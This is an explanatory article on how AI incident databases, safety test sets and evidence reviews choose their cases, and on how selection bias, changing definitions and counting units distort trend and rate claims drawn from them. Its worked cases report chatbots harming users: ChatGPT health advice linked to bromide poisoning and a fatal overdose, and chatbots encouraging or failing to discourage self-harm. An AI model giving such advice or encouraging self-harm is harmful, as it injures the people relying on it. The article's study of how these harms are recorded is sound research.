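# Documented inclusion criteria for AI incident databases, safety test sets and reviews of AI risk

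## What is collected about AI failures, and for what use

An AI incident is an event that implicates an AI system in actual harm, and an AI incident database is a public record of such events. Two of the best-known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a small American non-profit, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In the spring of 2026, AIID held 1,460 incidents and AIM held 14,530 incidents and hazards. The OECD defines a hazard as an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident. Both totals come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to draw careful conclusions from such records.

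AIM's total is larger than the AIID's partly because 5,312 of its records are hazards, although the AIID also admits near harm. The remaining 9,218 are incidents, still about six times the AIID's total. Much of the rest of the gap probably reflects method, since software fills AIM from world news while human editors fill the AIID from links that people send in. Neither total measures how dangerous AI systems are. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes people's readiness to notice and report an incident, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred (the exposure), and the frequency of harm per unit of use. They still think so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some double counting gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

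### Three kinds of collection

A collection is any body of cases that someone selected and that others use as evidence. Incident databases are one kind. Claims about AI risk also rest on safety test sets, which are fixed sets of prompts, tasks or scenarios that testers run on a model to measure whether it behaves safely. The AILuminate benchmark is a current example. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under ordinary use. But every model did worse when testers used prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, so the results depended on the choice of prompts.

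An evidence review gathers and weighs published findings on a question. The most prominent current one is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Mengesha and colleagues rely on for their picture of the field. More than 100 experts wrote it, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by over 30 countries and international organisations. Like people who compile incident databases and test sets, they had to decide what to include, but they were selecting studies rather than events or prompts.

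### Where the AIID came from

The Partnership on AI, an association of technology companies and civil society groups, launched the AIID in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, described the design and the two systems it was modelled on. The first was the record of aviation accidents in the United States, which indexes each event by details such as location, aircraft and phase of flight, and also keeps a full narrative. McGregor partly credited such record-keeping for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger-mile since 1970. The second was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, the public catalogue of software flaws, which then had 141,076 entries. The AIID took from it the idea of giving each incident a permanent number. Any quantity of press reports can be linked to one number, and outsiders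 can add their own classifications without changing the underlying record.

US law requires the aviation industry to report its accidents and incidents to the Federal Aviation Administration. No such duty existed for AI, so the AI Incident Database's first incidents had to be found by searching. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, the search began with links supplied by two researchers, Roman Yampolskiy and Catherine Olsson. A research assistant, Sam Yoon, searched Google for keywords drawn from these links, opened the potentially relevant results on the first three pages, and kept those with good information about the event. Other incidents found along the way were also included. Yoon left out results that were hypothetical or academic, or that involved no real harm.

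This is more than many collections disclose, but it is not enough to repeat the search. The description gives neither the keywords nor the dates, and Google's ranking must have determined much of what Yoon saw. The project advises readers to treat the database as representative of "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the popular or research press, and not of all known incidents. The same page's description of the database as "dominated" by this first collection is out of date. By spring 2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, so the original thousand or so reports make up perhaps a sixth of the material.

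### Who runs the databases now

The AIID now belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, which exists to maintain it, with substantial support from the Digital Safety Research Institute. The database lists Sean McGregor, the executive director, and Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, as the people who resolve incoming submissions. Anyone may submit a link, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors, but Atherton alone has 3,336 reports on the site's public leaderboard. One of the two people who screen submissions has therefore also supplied more than half of them. Small volunteer projects often work this way, and Atherton's diligence is probably why the AIID is as full as it is, but its coverage depends heavily on what he reads.

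An OECD expert group develops AIM with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how AIM collects events from the news. A commercial news platform, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM retrieves the events that carry AI-related tags. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The individual articles are then labelled too, and a majority of them can overturn the event's label. Of roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day, the OECD says in one place that around 10 are kept as incidents or hazards, and in another that AIM detects 30 a day on average. It acknowledges that these are likely only a subset of the incidents and hazards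 worldwide.

The third large database, the AIAAIC Repository, covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Charlie Pownall founded it in 2019, according to the research blog beSpacific. It began as a private project on reputational risk and later became an open, public-interest resource independent of government and industry, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. A list made to track reputational damage would tend to favour incidents that caused public embarrassment, but how far this origin still affects the contents would have to be checked against the entries.

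The MIT AI Incident Tracker labels incidents from the AIID but adds no new cases. According to its *Harm Taxonomy*, a language-model pipeline built and operated by the company Arcola AI processes the reports and rates the severity of each incident in 13 categories of harm. The tracker also sorts incidents by the headings of the MIT AI Risk Repository, an evidence review that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The tracker's operators warn that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable.

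The other databases are also connected. McGregor's 2020 paper thanks Pownall as one of the people whose collecting contributed to the AIID. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), a study that pooled the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC, describes all three as collections of incidents from publicly available news media, and Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM probably share many of their sources. Agreement between two of these databases is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears, and agreement between the tracker and the AIID on the number of incidents does not confirm that number.

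### From an event to a record

One case shows how a harm comes to be recorded in an incident database. A 60-year-old man consulted ChatGPT about his diet and then replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide that he bought online. About three months later, in 2024, he was in hospital for three weeks with bromide poisoning and psychosis. His doctors published a case report on 5 August 2025, Live Science and other outlets covered it, and the AI Incident Database recorded the case as Incident 1166.

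Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a chatbot's health advice injures people. The *target population* is every case the conclusion is meant to cover, recorded or not. Here, that means every such injury, including injuries to patients who never mentioned the chatbot to a doctor, and no database contains them all.

The *source list* is the set of outlets, archives, contributors or datasets in which collectors look for candidates. For AIM, it is the news outlets that Event Registry covers. For the AIID, it is whatever contributors come across and send in, mostly news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Both could find the bromide case because the doctors wrote it up and journalists read their account. If the doctors had only treated the man, the case would very likely be in neither.

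*Inclusion criteria* are the rules for deciding whether a candidate is included. The AI Incident Database (AIID) requires an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The word "alleged" matters in this case because the record rests on the patient's report that the substitution followed a consultation with ChatGPT. Other databases word their rules differently, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that repositories with different definitions may capture different types of event. The rules can also change within one database. The AIID describes its criteria as adaptive, with "a growing rule set" in its Editor's Guide, so records from 2021 and 2026 may not have met the same criteria.

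*Screening* means applying those criteria to each candidate. Atherton is the editor on Incident 1166, while in AIM a language model would have made the screening decision. The *inclusion probability* of a case in the target population is its chance of getting through all of these steps.

The last item is the *counting unit*, or what one record stands for. Incident 1166 holds five reports (the journal article and four press pieces) but counts as one incident. For the whole AIID, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a March 2026 figure from the MIT tracker of 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents. Using the number of reports as a count of AI failures would overstate the number of incidents about fourfold.

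It is harder to tell what one AIM record represents. OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Advice Allegedly Leads to Fatal Overdose* (2026), a record from 12 May 2026, concerns a 19-year-old whose parents say that ChatGPT advised him to combine Xanax, kratom and alcohol. OECD's *ChatGPT Implicated in Multiple Fatal Incidents* (2026), from the next day, combines what appears to be the same overdose with two poisonings in South Korea and a shooting in Florida. One death thus seems to appear in two records, one of which also covers unrelated events. The number of records can also far exceed the number of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM's US records for 2025 for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm, and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and articles that only discussed the general pattern, three individual cases remained.

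### What people do with the counts

Selection of this kind matters mainly because people use the databases for more than reading about individual cases, most often to make claims about trends. Stanford HAI reports that the AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and presents this as a continued rise in documented incidents. Our World in Data charts earlier data from the same series in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) and cautions that the figures for past years keep changing as editors add old cases. Incident dates can also distort trends. The AIID dates the bromide poisoning by the publication of the case report, so it adds to the 2025 rise in a chart by incident date, although the man fell ill in 2024.

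*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched incidents against the risk disclosures that 328 companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For half of the 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after them, the company had not disclosed that type of risk in either. The study screened AIM's records again for actual harm and merged duplicates across databases, but 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents in its starting pool came from AIM and only 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC together. Event Registry's coverage therefore strongly influences which companies appear in the comparison and for what.

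Insurers turn to public records because they have little other data. When the Lloyd's Market Association looked into AI risks in mid-2025, it had no market underwriting or claims data to examine, so it surveyed its members' opinions. Swiss Re Institute's *Growing number of AI incidents* charts the increase using the AIID and a database of lawsuits. The Reuters story *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025) cites the MIT tracker for the claim that incidents of harm are increasing. The tracker's cases come from the AIID, so the two publications are not fully independent evidence of the trend. Litigation records are also selective because, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes, many disputes settle out of court and suits often resolve months or years after the event.

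The evidence on regulation shows intended use more than actual use. The OECD introduced AIM as a source of real-time evidence for policy and regulatory decisions. Mengesha and colleagues discussed their method for estimating trends in interviews with 42 AI risk and safety professionals. They list updates to the EU AI Act's Code of Practice among the applications that came up. Neither source identifies a rule that a regulator changed because of a database count.

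Incident records also influence what people test. McGregor intended this from the start, and gave the example of a Chinese system that publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after it detected her picture on the side of a bus. Engineers who build image recognition for self-driving cars, McGregor wrote, must include such cases in their safety tests. More recent work does this systematically. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilds publicly reported failures of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as controlled experiments, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) offers its records as starting points for test scenarios. The reason to use real incidents, according to Kong (2026) in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, is that categories of risk drawn from theory or regulation may miss the ways in which deployed systems actually fail. But gaps in an incident collection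 carry over into the tests built from it. If no journalist reported a failure, test designers have nothing to rebuild, and a model can score well on a test set that omits it.

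## How selection changes a conclusion

Every incident collection has gaps, but a gap does not by itself make a conclusion wrong. If a database held a random 1% of AI incidents, its total would be far too low, but the share that involved chatbots would be about right. *Selection bias* is an error in a conclusion caused by differences in inclusion probability between kinds of case, which can be defined by type of harm, company, country or year. The same database can therefore support a sound conclusion on one question and a biased one on another.

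People often confuse selection bias with other problems, including chance error and wrong labels. Chance error from a small sample shrinks as the collection grows, but selection bias stays the same size if editors keep adding records in the same way. A wrong label is a mistake about a case already in the collection, such as blaming an AI system for a crash that a human driver caused. Someone can correct it by rereading the record, but rereading won't reveal the cases that were left out.

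A disagreement over definitions is about which events belong in the target population. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that three recorded cases it cites may or may not be AI incidents, depending on the definition. Even with a complete record of everything that happened, two people using different definitions would arrive at different counts, and neither count would be wrong. Selection bias arises when someone uses a database built on a narrow definition to answer a question posed under a broader one.

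### The six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe entry into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters, all of which an incident must pass. In their example of a case likely to pass, an American chatbot gives a shocking reply that goes viral, and the company issues a statement. In their example of a case unlikely to pass, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes, no one has the resources to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. The passing rates in this table are invented, and each applies only to cases that passed the filters above it.

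| Filter | What has to happen | Viral chatbot reply | Biased credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is noticeable | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.8 | 0.4 |
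| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Inclusion probability** | **All six rates multiplied** | **0.47** | **0.004** |

A chatbot case is at most four times as likely as a credit-scoring case to pass any single filter, but 108 times as likely to pass them all. Because the pass rates multiply, fixing one filter has a limited effect. If the database doubled its capture rate for credit-scoring cases, their probability of inclusion would still be under 1%, because most of them drop out long before an editor could see them.

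Even a fatal crash can go unreported for weeks if the manufacturer doesn't know about it. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US federal road-safety agency, requires named carmakers to report certain crashes that happen while driving automation is on. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describe two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators contacted the company. Ford collected data from its vehicles but had not designed the system to transmit information about crashes.

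Incidents are also collected irregularly. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media to the AI Incident Database (AIID). One contributor described looking for more articles about an incident until new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out.

### The effect on a proportion

Suppose that a share *p* of all AI failures cause harm. A harmful failure has inclusion probability *a*, and a harmless one has inclusion probability *b*. Out of *N* failures, the collection will then hold about *N* × *p* × *a* harmful ones and *N* × (1 − *p*) × *b* harmless ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of harm among the recorded cases:

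observed odds = true odds × (*a* / *b*)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 failures (10%) cause harm, and harmful failures have a 50% chance of entering a collection while harmless ones have a 10% chance. The collection would then hold about 50 harmful failures and 90 harmless ones, so about 36% of its records would show harm. The odds of harm rise from 1:9 to 5:9 because harmful failures are five times as likely to be included. Inclusion probabilities of 5% and 1% would also give 36%, because only their ratio matters. Collecting more records in the same way would reduce the margin of error from about 8 percentage points either way with 140 records to about 2.5 with 1,400, but the estimate would stay near 36% when the true share is 10%.

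The formula holds for any kind of case, including prompts that a test designer keeps because a model failed on them. Mengesha and colleagues found a likely real example in Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. In the 2025 edition, 927 of 3,336 security incidents in finance and insurance were confirmed breaches, or 28%. Among the sector's organisations with 1,000 or more employees, the figure was about 87%. Large institutions are unlikely to be three times as bad at stopping an attack as the sector overall. Mengesha and colleagues think that these institutions deal with harmless incidents internally, and that Verizon's sources hear of an incident mainly when a breach requires outside investigators.

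Selection can also make a type of harm underrepresented. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources favour acute and legally visible events. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a reportable event, so such harms probably make up a smaller share of recorded harms than of actual harms.

Anyone who knew *a* / *b* could divide it out, but it is usually unknown. If we know only that harmful failures are between one and ten times as likely to be included as harmless ones, an observed share of 36% fits any true share from about 5% to 36%. With no assumption at all, the range is almost useless. In the example above, the collection lacks 860 of the 1,000 failures, so the true share could be anywhere from 5%, if all of those were harmless, to 91%, if all were harmful. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying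 Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend bounds of this kind for studies that use the AIID, and note that they widen as the unreported fraction grows. A second source of data can sometimes narrow the bounds.

### The effect on a trend

A yearly count is the product of three quantities:

count = exposure × harm rate × inclusion probability

The proportional change in the count is therefore the product of the proportional changes in use, harm rate and inclusion probability. Suppose that people use a system 10 million times in the first year, that it causes 100 harms per million uses, and that a database records 10% of them. That gives 1,000 harms and 100 records. In the second year, use rises fourfold to 40 million, the harm rate halves to 50 per million, and growing interest raises the inclusion probability to 15%. That gives 2,000 harms and 300 records. The count has tripled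 (4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3) and total harm has doubled, although the harm rate per use has halved.

An incident count can therefore rise while a technology becomes safer per use, but people regularly take a rising count to mean that the technology is becoming less safe. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports the AIID's rise from 149 incidents in 2023 to 362 in 2025 under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm", and interprets such increases as a sign that deployment is outpacing the capacity to assure safety. Documented harm did increase, by a factor of 2.4. But if use grew by more than that and the probability of inclusion stayed the same, the rate of harm per use fell.

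*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that use grew much more than incidents did. Its index of incidents with frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, rose 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025, while its index of usage rose 19-fold. Incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%, which the report presents as a sign of growing reliability. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for a company in the AI insurance business.

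However, this ratio still contains the inclusion probability. According to the report, underreporting to the AIID has probably grown as individual failures become too routine for the press, and this probably far outweighs the effect of rising public attention. If so, part of the apparent improvement comes from missing records. In defense of the trend, the report notes that the ratio falls whichever single data source is left out, and that some of its other sources err in the opposite direction, since companies that invest in detection find more violations. These are fair points, but leaving out one source at a time cannot reveal an error that several sources share, and three yearly data points are too few to settle the matter.

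Compulsory reporting makes this easier to judge. Mengesha and colleagues compared crashes of self-driving vehicles reported to NHTSA in 2024 and 2025. Reports rose from 537 to 1,021, but by their estimate the distance driven rose from 57 to 187 million miles, so reported crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4. On 16 June 2025, however, NHTSA added a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes and mostly stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. Both changes would lower the count, but to explain the whole fall they would have had to remove well over half of the reports from mid-June on, so some of the improvement is probably real.

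### When a bias cancels

If the inclusion probability is the same in both years, it cancels out of the comparison. A database that records 2% of incidents every year shows the right trend, apart from random variation. Stanford HAI cautions that the AIID leans toward English-language media and high-visibility incidents, but a constant lean would not distort the growth rate of the incidents it covers. Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel between periods if the method of measurement stays fixed.

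Even when editors apply the same rules for years, the incident count can rise because journalists and the public become more interested in AI. More people then attribute harms to AI, and more of those people report them, before editors apply their rules. Attention tends to grow along with use, so this bias raises the count in the same years that greater exposure does.

Drug safety offers a parallel. In 2017 a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox, with the same active ingredient as before, came onto the French market amid widespread media coverage. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects that year, 42% of the yearly total for all drugs, and researchers who looked for a pharmacological explanation found none. The surge in reports is poor evidence of an equal surge in harm, though some of the complaints may have been justified.

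Something similar may have happened with chatbots and self-harm. Between 2024 and 2025, the American cases that Mengesha and colleagues matched rose from two to 12 in the AIID and from eight to 77 in AIM. These counts include duplicates and general articles. Their separate estimate of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose only from 2.4 million to 4 million, while conversations in which users sought such support tripled. The estimate also has weaknesses, since it extends OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots.

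*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AIID with collision reports from California, which requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. If the AIID picked up a constant share of such events, its monthly counts should rise and fall with the state's. The correlation between the two from 2019 to early 2025 was 0.12, and it was not significant even after allowing for delays of up to six months. This is weaker evidence that the share changed than it looks, because the AIID had at most four incidents in any month, and with numbers that small, chance alone would weaken the correlation. But it does show that the AIID's monthly counts are no guide to the monthly number of collisions.

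### False associations

Selection can also make two unrelated traits appear related. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Even if ear and throat infections occur independently, the clinic's patients without an ear infection are more likely than those with one to have a throat infection, because they must have come for some other reason. Epidemiologists call this *collider bias*, because two causes "collide" in a common effect, here a visit to the clinic. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that causal researchers often reserve the term "selection bias" for this case.

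In an incident database, the common effect is inclusion, and its two causes might be the severity of the harm and the fame of the company. The following numbers are again invented. Of all incidents at famous companies, including those missing from the database, 20% are severe, and the share is the same at obscure companies.

| Company | Harm | Real incidents | Inclusion probability | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
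| Famous | Severe | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Famous | Minor | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| Obscure | Severe | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Obscure | Minor | 400 | 2% | 8 |

In the database, 33% of the famous companies' incidents are severe (80 of 240), against 83% of the obscure companies' (40 of 48). The gap arises because famous companies' minor incidents make the news, while obscure companies' incidents are reported mainly when they are severe. A reader who didn't know this would conclude that obscure companies build far more dangerous systems. If fame multiplied the inclusion probability by the same factor for severe and minor harms, this false association would disappear, although famous companies would still be overrepresented.

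Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that selection can substantially distort associations. They observe that researchers commonly assume it has little effect on these, while accepting that it distorts estimates of how common something is. This problem could affect the study of corporate risk disclosures by Allmendinger and colleagues. They acknowledge that their databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies, and that the share of incidents whose risk a company had failed to disclose may be different for companies with less coverage.

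### What a selected collection can support

Selection only leaves cases out, so one verified record is enough to show that a kind of failure has happened, however biased the collection. The number of distinct, verified cases is also a minimum for the total. An absence of records supports much less, since the failure may never have occurred or selection may have excluded it.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, makes much the same distinction for its voluntary reporting system, which pilots and controllers have used since 1976 to report unsafe situations. It advises against using the reports to determine distributions or trends, but considers them potentially very effective for identifying hazards and the precursors of accidents. An AI incident database could likewise justify a new safety test or an investigation without any estimate of how often such incidents occur.

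Estimating how often a failure happens from a collection also requires the exposure and the inclusion probability. Comparing companies requires these two figures for each company. When NHTSA published its first crash data under the reporting order, it stated that no one could use them to compare the safety of manufacturers. The agency did not have the number of vehicles or the miles driven, and a carmaker whose vehicles automatically transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain.

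News-based counts have the same defects, and there is no legal duty to report. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* tabulated AIID data in which Tesla had 39 incidents, the most of any deployer, and the self-driving taxi company Cruise had 12. Tesla is far more famous and has far more cars on the road, which could raise its count. The two counts also measure different things. Abraham and colleagues excluded Tesla's incidents from their study of self-driving cars because a human was supposed to be supervising the car in every one.

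## What counts as an AI incident, and as one incident

Anyone compiling an AI incident database must first decide which events qualify and where one event ends and the next begins. A definition that excluded cars under human supervision, for example, would have kept Tesla's 39 incidents out of the AI Incident Database (AIID). The three large public databases differ on both decisions, as do the laws that now require companies to report some incidents to governments.

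### The AIID's five questions

The AIID's current rules date from 1 October 2026, when its two editors published a second, much longer version of their guide. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to put five questions to every candidate:

1. *Is there a specific event?* The editor must be able to identify a single occurrence or a traceable series. An article about a danger in general, or about a trend, does not qualify.
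2. *Can the editor identify an AI system?* Nobody needs to know the exact model, but the source has to establish that AI played a part.
3. *Did the AI system help to cause the harm?* It is not enough that an AI company appears in the story.
4. *Was there harm, or credible near harm?* Someone or something must have suffered more than ordinary inconvenience, or have come close to it.
5. *Is the evidence adequate?* At least one source has to support the essentials of the event.

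For the third question, editors apply a *but-for* test, as lawyers do. They exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only or main cause, and deliberate misuse counts as well as malfunction. The test is hardest to apply to fraud. A scammer who has a chatbot polish an email might have defrauded the same victim with a clumsier one, but the AI's contribution is much harder to dispute if the scammer clones the voice of the victim's daughter. Editors have to guess from press reports what would have happened without the AI, so two careful editors could well disagree.

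The threshold for harm is low. A court filing that someone later corrected, an unjustified account suspension or a narrowly avoided collision may qualify. Near harm has a stricter definition. The system must have helped start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something independent of the system must have interrupted that chain. In one of Atherton and McGregor's examples, a bank employee steps in when the victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer the money.

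The AI Incident Database (AIID) does not require proof as adequate evidence. It records public allegations without ruling on each one, so its editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" where a claim is open to dispute. Candidates without a qualifying event may still enter the database as *issues*, which are alleged harms that have not yet occurred or been detected, roughly what the OECD calls hazards. The AIID proposed the issues tier after its editors had worked through more than 2,000 reports.

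Editors may depart from any of these rules if following it to the letter would make a record misleading, hard to read or unfair to the evidence. Atherton and McGregor ask for a brief note when a departure affects certain matters, such as an incident's date, its boundary or the naming of a victim, but they don't list the decision to admit an event among them. If an event in the AIID seems to fail one of the five questions, an outsider may therefore be unable to tell whether the editor made an exception or a mistake.

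### How AIM admits an event

The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four kinds of harm. These are injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

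The OECD defines incidents and hazards but has no separate category for near harm. If a worker cuts the power to a flailing robot before it hurts anyone, the event is an incident in the AIID and a hazard in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The two databases' incident totals would therefore differ even if both had found the same events.

In AIM, software applies the definitions every day, in five steps:

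1. It retrieves news events from Event Registry that carry tags such as "generative AI", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition".
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same two models classify each article about the event, this time from the article's own text, and the most common label wins. If the models had called an event an incident but then label two of its three articles as hazards, it becomes a hazard. If no article qualifies, the event drops out.
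4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and details such as the type and severity of harm. It works from three articles, which the software picks from different outlets by the outlets' rank in their own countries.
5. The software compares the new summary with the ten most similar ones already in AIM, and o3-mini judges whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, AIM gains a record.

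The majority vote makes the result depend on how journalists describe an event, as well as on any mistakes the models make. A near miss will probably count as an incident if most outlets describe it as an accident with minor injuries, and as a hazard if most describe it as a warning. When an event has only two or three articles, a single article can decide how it is classified.

The method has also changed, which can affect trends. The OECD dates this pipeline to November 2024 and is still relabelling older records, which it had selected with earlier machine-learning techniques. The pipeline uses o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, so the OECD must have changed at least that component since November.

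The OECD gives two figures for the pipeline's yield, around 10 and around 30 incidents and hazards a day, which are hard to reconcile. By spring 2026 the pipeline had been running for roughly 500 days, so it would have produced about 5,000 records at the lower rate and about 15,000 at the higher. The higher number exceeds AIM's entire total of 14,530, which also covers earlier years. The figure of 30 may be a recent rate or a count of items before merging, but the OECD does not explain it. Counting the records is therefore a more reliable way to measure AIM's growth than using either figure.

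### AIAAIC's public events

The AIAAIC Repository has the loosest wording on harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its 2025 definition describes an incident as a sudden event that becomes public, amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and causes or could cause harm. An earlier wording, which *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* reproduces, does not mention harm.

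AIAAIC counts an event as an incident only if it "becomes public". The AIID and AIM also work from public sources, but for them publicity limits which incidents the database can find, not what counts as an incident. If a bank's model wrongly refuses a thousand loans and nobody outside the bank learns of it, the database has missed an incident under the AIID's definition, but under AIAAIC's there was no incident to miss. A researcher who uses AIAAIC's definition to set the target population therefore stops counting most unreported events as missing, and can draw conclusions only about harms that became public.

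Read literally, the word "sudden" excludes harms that build up slowly, such as a growing dependence on a chatbot. AIAAIC may still include some of these, since it records issues as well as incidents. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that AIAAIC held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, and notes that it also covers wider effects such as job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing.

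### Five hard cases

This table compares verdicts on the same events under all three sets of rules. The first four AIID verdicts are Atherton and McGregor's own. The AIM and AIAAIC verdicts are inferences from the wording of their definitions, and a real screener might decide otherwise.

| Event | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper shows that a type of model is open to a theoretical attack | Issue | Hazard, if the press covers it | Probably not an incident |
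| A chatbot service goes down and thousands of users complain | Outside scope | Probably unrelated | Possibly an incident |
| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Usually not near harm | Arguably a hazard | Possibly an incident |
| Ordinary poor access controls expose data that a company held for AI training | Outside scope | Arguably an incident | Probably an incident |
| A court filing cites invented cases, and its author denies using AI | Incident, if the sources support an allegation | Depends on the articles | Probably an incident |

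AIAAIC's definition includes "disruption", so it covers outages. Atherton and McGregor exclude outages unless they have serious consequences, such as interrupting emergency care, and they warn editors not to treat the number of complaints as a substitute for harm. A large outage at a popular chatbot could produce hundreds of news articles, so a looser rule would let in many events that harmed nobody.

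In the robot's case, the AIID editors take the success of a built-in safeguard as evidence that the system was safe enough. This makes the database less useful for studying safeguards. If a robot's automatic cut-off had to act every week, engineers would want to know, but the AIID would normally hold no incident until the cut-off failed and someone had to step in.

The databases would treat the leak differently because they require different causal links to AI. The breach would have happened in the same way if the company had collected the data for a marketing campaign, so it fails the AIID's but-for test. The OECD's definition also covers harm that the *development* of an AI system indirectly leads to, and collecting training data is part of development. AIAAIC describes its subject as incidents and controversies "driven by and relating to" AI, algorithms and automation, and "relating to"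 is broad enough to cover almost any story involving AI.

The court filing comes from a real divorce appeal in the Nebraska Supreme Court, *Prososki v. Regan*. The husband's brief cited cases that do not exist and attributed invented quotations to real ones. The wife's side blamed generative AI. The husband's lawyer denied using it, and blamed a cracked laptop screen and the filing of the wrong draft. In a ruling on 20 March 2026, the judges struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline, as Nebraska Public Media reported in *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026). They described the fictitious material only as potentially AI-generated, because their analysis was the same whether or not AI had produced it.

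The court could leave open whether AI was involved, but an incident database cannot, since without AI there is no AI incident. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, an editor could have defended either including or excluding the case on the day of the ruling. An allegation in a public source can be enough, provided that the record presents it as an allegation, but editors must also check that the source describes the material as AI-generated and not merely as suspect.

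In this case, the lawyer admitted within a month that he had used AI, and the court suspended him on 16 April, according to *Nebraska Suspends Omaha Attorney for AI-Faked Citations in Divorce Appeal*, a commentary by Jimenez on a divorce-law website. If his denial had held up, Atherton and McGregor's rule would have called for revising, reclassifying or removing the record. AIM has less opportunity to revise a record, because its software writes the summary when it adds the record and then attaches new articles for only a few days.

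### When many reports are one incident

The AIID attaches later articles, lawsuits, recalls and fines to the original incident rather than counting them as new incidents. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, that is still one incident. In 2024, the database had over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The ratio was about the same in March 2026, which is weak evidence that editors still group reports in much the same way.

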